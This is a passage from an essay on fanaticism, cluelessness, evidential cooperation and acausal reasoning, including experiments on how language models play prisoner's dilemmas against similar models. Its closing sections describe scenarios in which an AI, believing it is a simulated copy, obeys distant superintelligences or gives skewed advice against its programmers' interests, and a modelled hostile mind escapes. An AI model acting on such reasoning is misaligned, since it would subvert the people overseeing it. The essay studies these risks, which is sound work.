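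Anyone who pays the mugger is what philosophers call a fanatic, someone who would give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one good for 100 years at 99.8 percent, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person dies that night.

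A theory of value can imply that one of the trades is not worth making no matter how much the reward grows, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. It can imply that the final ticket is worth taking, which amounts to fanaticism. Or it can imply that A is not always better than C when A is better than B and B is better than C.

Timidity and fanaticism both have strange consequences in other cases. The most natural reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit. In a utopia with a glorious history, the total might already be so close to the limit that helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. The utopians might then do better to choose a policy that would help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory were right that their history was terrible. Fanatics prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They might spend nearly all their resources looking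 for infinite value long after becoming almost certain that there was none to find.

The choice also matters outside thought experiments. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell, 2023) cites an estimate by Bostrom that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a million million million million is better than saving 100,000 lives. Someone who acts on that estimate would fail to save 100,000 people and almost certainly achieve nothing by it.

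### How separability leads to fanaticism

Planners who dismiss distant galaxies rely on separability. Under this principle, an uncertain option *X* is better than another, *Y*, if and only if *X* with some background is better than *Y* with the same background. Beckstead and Thomas found that rejecting fanaticism violates separability.

Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters. Option *X* has a 99 percent chance of creating 1,000 lives. Option *Y* creates 10 lives in the remaining 1 percent of cases. *X* is plainly better. Now add a distant galaxy that contains 10 lives in exactly the cases where *X* would succeed:

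| | 99% of cases | 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | 1,000 | 0 |
| *Y* | 0 | 10 |
| Distant galaxy | 10 | 0 |
| *X* with the galaxy | 1,010 | 0 |
| *Y* with the galaxy | 10 | 10 |

By separability, *X* is still better when we count the galaxy. So a 99 percent chance of 1,010 lives is better than a certainty of 10. By the same reasoning, a 98 percent chance of some far larger number is better than a 99 percent chance of 1,010. Repeating this in small enough steps leads to fanaticism, the view that any probability above zero of enough lives is better than a certainty of 10. A planner who rejects one of the steps must accept that a galaxy nobody can affect changes the ranking of *X* and *Y*.

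Anyone who uses separability to dismiss unreachable galaxies can't easily dismiss the simulators as too improbable, because the same principle implies that a tiny probability of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good.

They could instead adopt Background Independence, which covers only backgrounds of known value. A planner who scores a total of *n* as −2<sup>−*n*</sup> satisfies it and isn't fanatical about gains, since no score can rise above zero. But Russell points out that such a rule is fanatical about losses. A certain loss of 10 units scores −1,024, while a one in a million chance of losing 30 scores about −1,075, so the planner would accept the certain loss to avoid the small risk of the larger one. Given several other assumptions about value and rational choice, Russell proves that ignoring known backgrounds always leads to fanaticism about gains, losses or both. In AI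 safety, where many remote possibilities are disasters, fanaticism about losses would be as disruptive as fanaticism about gains.

### Russell's proof and Wilkinson's reply

Russell also shows that separability for uncertain options conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of lives matters. He adapts an earlier proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that uses the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads. Lottery *W* creates 2 lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Its expected value is infinite because each possible length of the game adds 1 to it. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities as *W*, but each outcome creates one life fewer, so *W* dominates both.

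The trick is to make *X* and *Y* depend on an extra coin. If it lands heads, *X* creates just 1 life, and *Y* creates twice as many as *W*, minus one. If it lands tails, they swap roles. The table shows the first three possibilities for each side of the extra coin:

| | Heads, 1st flip | Heads, 2nd | Heads, 3rd | Tails, 1st flip | Tails, 2nd | Tails, 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
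| *X* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| *Y* | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* and *Y* together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

*X* has one chance in two of creating 1 life, one in four of creating 3, and one in eight of creating 7. Suppose one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. *W* is better than *X*, so by separability two copies of *W* are better than *X* with *W*. *W* is also better than *Y*, so *X* with *W* is better than *X* with *Y*. Two copies of *W* are therefore better than *X* with *Y*. But the two pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land.

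One way to avoid fanaticism is to give up stochastic dominance, but then which of two fair coins decides an outcome could matter morally. Another is to deny that gains in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another. If each galaxy's value has an upper limit, separability survives, but fanaticism fails because no good is large enough to justify pursuing it at the smallest probabilities. The drawback is that a galaxy could already contain so much value that adding happy people to it would hardly count.

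Wilkinson accepts the proof and relies instead on his weaker version of separability, which covers only statistically independent backgrounds. *X* and *Y* both depend on the extra coin, so the contradiction disappears. The table with the 99 percent chance no longer works either, because that galaxy's population depended on whether *X* succeeded. But the weaker version still leads to fanaticism through Tarsney's result about uncertain backgrounds.

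Wilkinson still has to explain why the weak principle should hold when the general one fails. He can't rely on his earlier argument about excavating the Indus Valley, which assumed that if we would reach the same verdict whatever we learned, we should reach it now. Russell shows that this assumption conflicts with fanaticism. A fanatic values a St Petersburg game above any prize it can pay. If there are two separate games, one slightly better than the other, then whatever the better game turned out to pay, the fanatic would rather have the other game, still unplayed. The assumption then implies that the fanatic should prefer the worse game before either is played, which contradicts its being worse.

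Wilkinson's new justification is narrower. Once we learn the value of an independent background, we face the same two options as before, with the same amount added to every outcome. If only the difference between outcomes matters, that amount is irrelevant, and so is our ignorance of it. In the two games, learning one result changes the comparison, so his principle doesn't apply. The new justification seems consistent, but a reader who finds fanaticism absurd could take it as a reason to reject even the weak principle. Russell thinks it premature to be confident in any of the consistent views.

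### Cluelessness and unawareness

Fanaticism requires a planner to take tiny probabilities seriously, but it doesn't settle whether they favor an act or count against it. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we rarely know this even for ordinary acts. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that much of this ignorance is harmless. Delaying a driver for a moment may change which children people conceive, but we have no evidence that this is more likely to produce a tyrant than to prevent one. She was more worried about cases in which we have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. The lab's greeting is such a case, because simulators might appreciate courtesy, but they might also want subjects who don't suspect anything.

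A planner's list of possibilities can leave some out. For example, a planner in 1800 could not have listed the operators of a computer that simulates our world, because nobody had built a computer. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have studied how people should reason when they know their list is incomplete, a condition philosophers call *unawareness*.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that unawareness leaves us without any impartial reason to prefer one act to another. To have such a reason, we would need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence across the cosmos, would give one act a higher expected value. DiGiovanni thinks our picture of the consequences is too coarse to provide those grounds, partly because we understand so little about superintelligence, space colonisation or other universes, and partly because people who try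 to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions.

The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out, so we can focus on the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects doesn't make them symmetrical. When we discover a new consideration, it should change our beliefs about what else we have missed, so we can no longer assume that the unknown effects cancel out. A commenter replies that this would be good news, because we could update our estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni responds that the evidence points in several directions and that its overall direction is unclear.

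Other critics say we also use rough models in everyday life, where we aren't clueless. DiGiovanni says we are clueless when a verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in the essay competition for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026, objects that it is unclear which cases meet this condition.

The argument also has consequences that a planner who only wants to ignore simulators would not want. If our ignorance of the cosmos removes the impartial reason to send a greeting, it also seems to remove the impartial reason to prevent human extinction, whose effects on the cosmos are just as obscure. DiGiovanni applies the argument to AI risk work as well. Anyone who rejects the impartial case for the greeting but accepts it for preventing extinction needs a rule that treats the two differently.

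### Four ways to respond

Philosophers have proposed several such rules. Applied to the greeting, they give these verdicts:

| Response | Verdict on the greeting |
|---|---|
| Discount tiny probabilities | Leave it out, because both chances are too small to count |
| Use imprecise probabilities | No verdict |
| Choose what does acceptably on every hypothesis | Leave it out, because some simulators would punish it |
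| Set aside what we cannot assess | Leave it out, because only the cost remains |

**Discounting.** In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. A forum summary of a paper by Petra Kosonen lists protection against Pascal's mugging as an advantage of this approach. But the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A half chance of ten happy years consists of countless specific futures, each very improbable, and a planner who ignored each one would ignore the whole chance. Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix that discounts only the best and worst extremes of an option's range of outcomes. It still needs a threshold, and a chance of 10<sup>80</sup> lives just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of one life just above it. For safety planning, the main problem is that small risks add up. A lab that ignores a one-in-a-million risk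 of disaster every time it runs a system, and runs it a million times, has ignored a 63 percent chance of disaster.

**Imprecise probabilities.** A planner can replace each number with a range. Suppose that each kind of simulator has a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 2 in a million. The greeting's expected value before costs is then anywhere from −1,500 to 1,500, so a planner who acts only when the whole range favors one choice cannot decide about the greeting. The planner can still make some ordinary decisions. A safeguard that gains 5,000 units, and might also please or annoy the simulators, is worth between 3,500 and 6,500. But the range widens as the stakes rise. With a stake of a trillion, the uncertainty is 1.5 million in either direction, and the planner cannot decide about the safeguard either.

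People who can't compare two options, A and B, may also make trades that leave them worse off. They might swap A plus a small bonus for B, then swap B for A without the bonus. DiGiovanni replies that this objection relies on a principle about sequences of choices that is less plausible than his own premises.

**Robustness.** Planners can look for options that, like food reserves, do acceptably on every hypothesis they consider. But the result depends on which hypotheses they include. If we add simulators who punish people for not greeting them, neither sending nor withholding the greeting is safe. Somebody can always invent such a simulator, so planners have to exclude hypotheses that seem too far-fetched, which again means discounting tiny probabilities. Unawareness creates the opposite problem, since a plan may look robust only because nobody has thought of the hypothesis on which it fails.

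**Setting aside what we cannot assess**, also called *bracketing*, means comparing options only by the effects we can weigh. It can distinguish the greeting from the prevention of extinction, because we can't tell whether simulators would like the greeting, but we know that a catastrophe would kill the people alive today. But bracketing could leave out the enormous number of people who might live later, and DiGiovanni notes that it arguably favours work on near-term problems. His *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) extends the idea to uncertainty about moral norms. Rules against dishonesty, for example, can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences.

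DiGiovanni objects to bracketing effects because the way we group them seems arbitrary. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 10 deaths in the next decade and cause 15 later, but would also have unpredictable later effects that might prevent or cause thousands of deaths. If we group the effects by date, we can assess the next decade but not the period after it, so we count only the 10 deaths prevented and adopt the safeguard. If we instead separate the predictable effects from the unpredictable ones, we count both the 10 deaths prevented and the 15 caused, and reject it.

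## Influence without causation

The argument for ignoring distant civilisations assumes that what happens there is independent of our choices. This assumption could be false even for a civilisation past the event horizon, if its members reason enough like us that their choices match ours. Philosophers often call such a link acausal influence, but *influence by correlation* is a plainer name, because neither side does anything to the other. Philosophers disagree about whether this link can give anyone a reason to act.

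### Newcomb's problem

The disagreement goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets it on a game show. You are about to receive an opaque box as a gift, and you may also take a transparent box that contains $1,000. Yesterday, a very reliable oracle predicted your choice. The opaque box now contains $1,000,000 if she predicted that you would leave the transparent box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take it. You are 99 percent sure that she was right.

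*Evidential decision theory* says that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how the world is. Leaving the $1,000 would be excellent news, because it would mean that the million is almost certainly there. The expected winnings are

$$\text{leave it: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{take it: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

An evidential theorist would leave the $1,000 even if the oracle were right only 51 percent of the time.

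*Causal decision theory* says you should choose an act by what it would cause. Nothing you do today can change what went into the box yesterday. If the chance that the million is there is *p*, leaving the $1,000 is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking it is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking it is better whatever *p* is. Kment describes a related argument. If you could look inside the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, so you should take both without looking. Evidential theorists answer that people who reason this way usually get $1,000, while those who leave the $1,000 usually get a million.

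### Playing against a near-copy

The prisoner's dilemma raises the same question without an oracle. Two players decide separately whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. These are your payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

You are better off by 1 if you defect, whatever the other player does. But each player gets 0 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate.

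Now suppose that the other player is a near-copy of you, as when two runs of the same AI model play each other. Let *P*(C | C) be the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and *P*(C | D) the probability that it cooperates if you defect. By evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth 3*P*(C | C) − 1 and defecting is worth 3*P*(C | D), so you should cooperate when

$$P(C \mid C) - P(C \mid D) > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

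If the two probabilities are 80 and 30 percent, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 0.9. If they are 60 and 40 percent, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1.2. A causal theorist can accept these probabilities and still defect in both cases, because switching acts would not cause the near-copy to switch too.

Other theories also favour cooperating. Under *functional decision theory*, the decision depends on whether the two choices are logically connected, as they are when two computers run the same program. Its defenders want it to recommend cooperating with near-copies too, but they haven't stated it precisely enough to show that it does. The writer Douglas Hofstadter proposed *superrationality*, the idea that two rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best if both choose it.

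### Ahmed's bet on the past

Newcomb's problem persuaded many philosophers that evidential decision theory is wrong. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has devised a case in which causal decision theory seems to go wrong instead. In Kment's version, you are certain that the laws of nature and the state of the universe yesterday determine everything you do today. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and either choice places a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state and the laws determine that you will keep it down:

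| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws of nature, so a causal theorist treats the proposition as settled. Raising your arm then pays $9 more whether the proposition is true or false, so the causal theorist raises it. But raising your arm makes you certain to lose $1, because the proposition is false if you raise it. You would be certain to win $1 by keeping it down, because the proposition would then be true. The philosopher James Joyce has questioned whether someone who is certain that the past has fixed their act faces a genuine decision at all.

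A second case doesn't require determinism. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, so at least one box contains $3. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as already settled, and so must give at least one of the boxes an even chance or better of containing $3. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the theorist pays $1 for it. But whichever box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and the theorist loses an average of 25 cents.

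Evidential decision theory also faces an awkward case. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a medical condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking would be evidence of the condition, so the theory seems to forbid it, even though abstaining would not reduce anyone's risk of cancer. The usual reply is that people already feel the desire to smoke before they decide. That desire is itself evidence of the condition, and acting on it provides no more. But this reply creates a problem for cooperating with distant minds. Once we know our own inclinations and reasons, our final choice may give us little further evidence about what those minds will do.

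Kment proposes mixing the two theories. We should evaluate our options by evidential decision theory on the assumption that facts we can't affect have already determined our act, and by causal decision theory on the opposite assumption. We then average the two results, weighted by how likely we think each assumption is. Suppose you play the near-copy and your choice shifts the probability that it cooperates by *d* on either assumption. If your credence in the first assumption is *q*, cooperating beats defecting by 3*qd* − 1. Someone who is half sure of the first assumption should therefore cooperate only if the shift exceeds two thirds, twice the threshold under evidential decision theory alone.

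### Cooperation across a very large universe

Near-copies are rare on Earth, at least among humans, but a very large universe might contain a great many. In 2017, Oesterheld combined this thought with the reasoning about near-copies, and Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred explained and defended the resulting proposal in 2024. They call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. It has the following steps:

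1. The universe is large enough to contain many agents who face choices like ours and reason about them much as we do.
2. If we decide to cooperate with such agents, our decision is evidence that they will cooperate too.
3. They and we care about what happens in places that we will never reach, although we want different things.
4. Each of us can do a lot for the others' values at a small cost to our own.
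5. So if we give some weight to their values, we should expect more of what we value to exist in the universe as a whole.

For example, suppose that a million distant civilisations share our values and a million others have different ones. Each civilisation, including ours, can give up 1 unit of what it values to create 3 units of what the other group values. Suppose also that our choosing to do so raises the probability that each of the others will do so by one in a thousand. We should then expect 1,000 more cooperators in each group. By our values, we lose 1 unit at home and 1,000 units from the civilisations that share our values, but we gain 3,000 from those that don't. The net gain is 1,999. If each group contains *M* civilisations and the shift is *d*, cooperating is worthwhile when

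$$M d\,(3 - 1) > 1$$

If each group has a million members, a shift of more than one in two million is enough, compared with more than one in three for a single near-copy.

The size of the universe makes this difference only because of step 3. When a distant civilisation creates something valuable where it lives, a planner who values distant lives as much as nearby ones gains, but one who cares only about Earth does not. On the evidential view, the value of the distant galaxies differs between options, so it doesn't cancel when the planner compares them.

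Causal theorists reject step 2 as a reason to act because they count only the 1 unit that we lose at home. William MacAskill and colleagues have argued that anyone unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right should usually follow the evidential one when many others' choices correlate with their own, because more is at stake if that theory is right. With only 1 percent credence in evidential decision theory, the planner in the example still gains 0.01 × 2,000 − 1 = 19 units in expectation. The argument assumes that we can compare stakes across theories of rational choice, and with a small enough credence it becomes a case of fanaticism.

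### Trade between agents who model each other

People often confuse evidential cooperation with *acausal trade*, in which each side helps the other on condition that the other helps in return. The two sides can't communicate, so each has to work out what the other will do, perhaps by simulating it or proving something about its program. Humans can't do this with a distant superintelligence. It might predict us accurately, but we can't tell whether it would keep its side of a bargain. Our behaviour therefore can't depend on whether it does, so it gains nothing by keeping its side. Evidential cooperation, if it works, doesn't require such modelling because it relies on similar agents making similar decisions.

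Minds that can model each other might also make threats through simulation, or settle on common norms, as *Acausal normalcy* proposes. A commenter on that piece asks whether civilisations that try to exploit such norms would automatically drop out of the group, as they do in evidential cooperation. In evidential cooperation, a civilisation that plans to take the benefits without contributing drops out because its plan is evidence that others like it plan the same.

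### Could our choices be correlated with those of aliens?

A tiny negative shift matters as much as a tiny positive one, so we can't assume cooperation is worthwhile just because the required shift is only one in two million. If our cooperating made each civilisation one in a thousand less likely to cooperate, we should expect to lose 2,001 units. Nobody can measure correlations this small with minds they have never met, so the planner may be as clueless here as about what simulators want.

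Defenders of evidential cooperation reply that the choice is very abstract. Distant agents may have different bodies, histories and technologies from ours, but some will have thought of this argument and be deciding whether to commit to benefiting everyone who makes the same commitment. On that question they are in much the same position as we are, which is some reason to expect their choices to correlate positively with ours.

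This reply works best for civilisations that know about as little as we do. A superintelligence might already know how civilisations like ours behave. It would then learn nothing new about our choices from its own, so it would have no evidential reason to cooperate with us. Some theorists try to avoid this result with *updatelessness*, which roughly means following the policy that would have looked best before learning the facts. But it is unclear how much knowledge to set aside, or which policy would then look best.

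Defenders also deny that they are relying on an unlikely outcome. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, if we have a small chance of being correlated with each of many civilisations, we are nearly certain to be correlated with some. This holds only if the chances are reasonably independent. If there is instead a one in a thousand chance that everyone's choices are correlated with ours and otherwise nobody's are, the expected number of extra cooperators is the same, but 999 times out of 1,000 we make the sacrifice for nothing. A planner who rejects fanaticism might accept the first gamble and refuse the second, at least if the chance were much smaller than one in a thousand.

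### What would distant agents want from us?

Even a strong correlation is no use if we don't know what would count as cooperating. We can help distant agents only by changing things within our own reach, so we need to know what they would like to exist here. If enough of them wanted our galaxy to contain green triangles, cooperation would require us to make green triangles. We might be able to infer some of their preferences from what evolved species tend to value, since many of our partners would have evolved or be the digital descendants of beings who did, but we know of only one technological species to generalize from.

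The two sides may also disagree about where cooperation begins. Suppose the other side can pay $1 to give us $10, give us $1 at no cost to itself, or do nothing for us. We might regard the free dollar as the least it could do, while it regards doing nothing as normal and the free dollar as generous. When both sides have many possible actions, there is no obvious way to match one side's actions with the other's.

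Nguyen and Aldred think these difficulties reduce the value of cooperating but don't eliminate it. They recommend leaving the details to people or AI systems who know more, and meanwhile favouring actions that many different agents would welcome. That seems sensible if the idea is right, but it means the other side's reward for our cooperation depends on work nobody has done.

For the present, proponents of evidential cooperation advise taking other moral views seriously and building AI systems that cooperate well. People who have never heard of the idea already recommend both, so the argument may add little, though Oesterheld thinks it adds a great deal. His personal guess is that if he and agents in his situation act on the idea, his values gain as much as they would if he and the agents who share those values had 1.5 to 5 times their resources. The idea could also have large consequences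 for an AI that founds colonies. An evidential theorist might want the AI to set aside some of the galaxy for things that no human cares about, which a causal theorist would regard as pure waste.

### How language models play against similar models

AI developers already face a version of the near-copy problem, because systems built on the same model often interact. Language models' training data also includes much of what people have written about Newcomb's problem. Their behaviour is evidence of which kind of reasoning an AI is likely to use, though not of which decision theory is correct.

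*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines prediction among agents that have partly conflicting interests and influence each other without communicating. Chan thinks such interactions could matter a great deal. Some recent models reason about superrationality, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. But Chan points out that cooperation between different models also takes other, possibly quite advanced, abilities. A model that simply expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with one that defects, losing 1 while the other gains 3 in the game above. There is some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

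Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how similar another player must be for a model to cooperate. They had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in seven decisions out of ten, and not at all at 100 percent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

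The six models' behaviour roughly fits evidential decision theory. Cooperating in effect lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and gives the other player 2, so the theory recommends it only if cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than one half. Many of the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. If the other player otherwise always defects, the threshold for cooperating is 50 percent similarity. If it otherwise does the opposite of what the model does, the threshold is 75 percent. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff and rarely to the good of both players, as an evidential theorist would when arguing for cooperation.

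But the models were bad at judging whether the similarity was relevant. In some runs, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two of the five models in this test recognised that such a score was meaningless, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent. Another test based the score on an exam of expert-level questions. The models almost always defected when the score measured how often two models gave the same answers, which was low. In a version where each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the scores were much higher, and so was cooperation. This matters for evidential cooperation because an AI would have to judge its own similarity to a civilisation past the horizon, with far less information, and these models tended to overestimate similarity.

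In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. The models seem to respond to correlation rather than kinship. An AI that reasoned this way would have no special reason to exclude aliens, provided it thought the correlation was real.

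Training can change which decision theory a model favours. In one experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. They scored each attempt by how well it did against other attempts in the same batch and reinforced those that scored above average. Cooperators help every attempt in the batch except themselves, so they can never score above average, and the training therefore favoured defection. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory was correct. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 of its answers switched from the evidential view to the causal one, and two switched the other way. The training was much simpler than what companies use for the systems they release, but the result suggests that developers could change how an AI reasons about distant minds through training that never mentions them.

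## AI systems that reason about distant minds

A civilisation past the event horizon can't send anything to Earth, but an AI on Earth can form beliefs about it and act on them. Those actions could do harm even if the civilisation didn't exist.

Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a distant superintelligence might influence an AI on Earth. Suppose the superintelligence wants our part of the universe used for its own purposes. It can't act here, but it can run many copies of AIs like ours on its own computers and give them the experiences an AI on Earth would have. An AI with those experiences can't tell whether it is the original. If our AI works out that a distant superintelligence would probably do this, it may conclude that it is probably one of the copies, which would give it a reason to care about what the superintelligence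 wants.

An AI told to do what its programmers really want can't observe them directly, so it has to infer who is behind the keystrokes it receives. If it thinks it is in a simulation, it may decide that the simulator is behind them. It could then hand Earth's future to the simulator, a distant superintelligence, while believing that it was obeying its programmers. An AI with other goals might obey the simulator in the hope of a reward.

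Nothing travels between galaxies in this scenario. Yudkowsky points out that the immediate harm comes from our own AI's model of distant minds. The influence is by correlation rather than one-way, because the distant superintelligence runs the copies only if it expects AIs like ours to predict that it will. Running them would take few resources compared with the possible gain, which might be billions of galaxies. The superintelligence would need even fewer if our AI believed in copies that nobody had run.

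Yudkowsky expects the manipulation to work by default under three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its experiences and counts "I am in a simulation" as one possible cause.
2. It thinks that distant superintelligences probably care about what happens in our region and probably use functional decision theory or something like it, which would let them treat their choices as linked to our AI's predictions of them.
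3. Its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, so a change in the beliefs can change what it tries to do.

A chess program meets none of these conditions. The second condition also fails if distant superintelligences follow causal decision theory, because running copies in another galaxy causes nothing to happen on Earth.

### How sure could an AI be that it was a copy?

If there are *n* copies of an AI and one original, and the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of them, its credence that it is a copy is *n*/(*n* + 1). With 999,999 copies, that is 99.9999 percent. This applies the arithmetic of Bostrom's simulation argument to a single AI.

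The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had drawn attention to the problem of AIs making mistakes because of their beliefs about simulations. *We can imagine two regimes* (Christiano, 2015) separates a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few such mistakes, and people limit the damage by correcting them. Christiano considers even this demanding, because every prediction system could make the same mistake at once and keep making it until a human stepped in. In the strong form, the AI is 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. He thinks an AI this confident would have failed to learn properly, because by the hundredth time it had wrongly expected a simulator to interfere, it should have stopped expecting it.

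Suppose the AI thinks that simulators, if there are any, have an even chance of interfering after each important decision. Each decision without interference then halves the odds that the AI is a copy, which start at 999,999 to 1 in favor. After 20 uneventful decisions the odds are slightly worse than even, and after 40 they are below one in a million.

Christiano also doubts that a good reasoner would weight all the copies equally. He mentions AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable way of predicting its observations. The simulation argument fails under some of those ways, so extra copies can't push the agent's credence that it is a copy arbitrarily close to certainty. If an AI gives a weight of 1 percent to a rule that leaves copies out, that credence stays below 99 percent, however many copies there are.

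Yudkowsky replies that the AI's belief that millions of copies of it exist may be true. If a distant superintelligence could manipulate our AI only when the AI correctly predicted that these copies exist, it would have reason to run them, since simulating an early AI would take it very little computing power. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then not help, so designers would need one that works even if the copies are real.

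The copies could also prevent the AI from learning what Christiano expects it to learn. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a LessWrong post on a closely related problem, quotes Wei Dai's suggestion that simulators could abandon each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from a point where nothing strange had happened. Every new copy would remember an uneventful past, so an AI that remembered 40 uneventful decisions would have learned nothing from them about whether the simulators would interfere after the next one.

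If the copies exist, equal weighting gives the right answer for 999,999 AIs out of a million and the wrong answer for the original, whose decisions affect Earth. A designer therefore has to ask what the AI should do given its uncertainty, as well as what it should believe.

### An honest oracle that gives bad advice

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* illustrates the difference between the two questions.

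In this post's example, humans have built an oracle, an AI that honestly predicts the results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and the humans ask whether their president is more likely to approve, in ten years, of going to war or giving in. By any ordinary calculation, the answer is war. But the oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle facing such a decision take little computing power, so it is probably in one. It also reasons that most civilisations able to run these simulations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore advises giving in, because those simulators would then show it an approving president.

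The oracle's prediction may be accurate for most of its copies and still be bad advice. Suppose there are 999 simulated oracles for each real one, and that the real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. Giving in leads to approval in 99.9 percent of cases. But if we weight each case by what is at stake, the simulated ones count for 999 and the real one for 1,000,000, so war is the better choice. The post concludes that people should ask for expected value rather than probability alone, which usually means acting as though the world is real. This works only if the simulators' rewards are small, because a simulator who promised a large enough reward outside the simulation could reverse the result.

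People affected by the decision may also have evidence that the oracle lacks. A farmer who loses his land to the aliens can argue that simulators who wanted only to fool an oracle would have little reason to simulate a farmer in detail. The oracle has no access to the farmer's experiences, so it can dismiss him as only text.

To be misled in this way, an AI also has to work out what the simulators want. If some would reward giving in and others would reward war, the AI may be as clueless as a lab deciding whether to greet its simulators. The oracle avoids this problem only because the example gives it vast powers of prediction. The post on Christiano's related argument lists further conditions for simulators in a different possible universe. Their universe must have simple laws and produce intelligent life fairly quickly. They must have a great deal of computing power and care very much about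 influencing universes they will never visit, and they may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. The post finds no obvious flaw in the logic but guesses that the problem wouldn't arise in practice. The post about the oracle also doubts that it matters in the intermediate term.

### Should early AI avoid thinking about aliens?

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes that the first advanced AI should be one that "just does not think about aliens, period." The proposal makes an exception for an AI that its designers have extremely good reason to trust. Besides the problem of copies, the entry gives three reasons:

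- An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail may in effect be running one, which might then escape from the model.
- The AI might give in to blackmail by a mind that it has only imagined.
- A detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain conscious beings, whom the AI could harm.

The entry argues that the ban would have little downside because no known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences. But it admits that a capable AI would naturally consider them, for example when trying to explain the Fermi paradox. Designers would have to stop it from pursuing a reasonable line of inquiry.

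In the comments on Arbital, Christiano argues that if humans can imagine such scenarios, trying to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering them seems futile. He is more hopeful about straightforward ways of preventing the harm. He also sympathises with researchers who find the subject a distraction until they have solved more pressing and less strange problems. A commenter on the other entry adds that warnings that sound crazy need especially strong support, because poorly supported ones make it harder for people to raise real concerns later.

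The same commenter isn't worried about a hostile mind inside the AI, because an AI with enough computing power to model one would already be thinking about how to think safely. For the commenter, the concern is whether the AI can judge its own weaknesses. The reply is that designers might build a powerful AI that deliberately uses only a fraction of its abilities, and a hostile mind inside it, though smaller, would not limit itself in this way.

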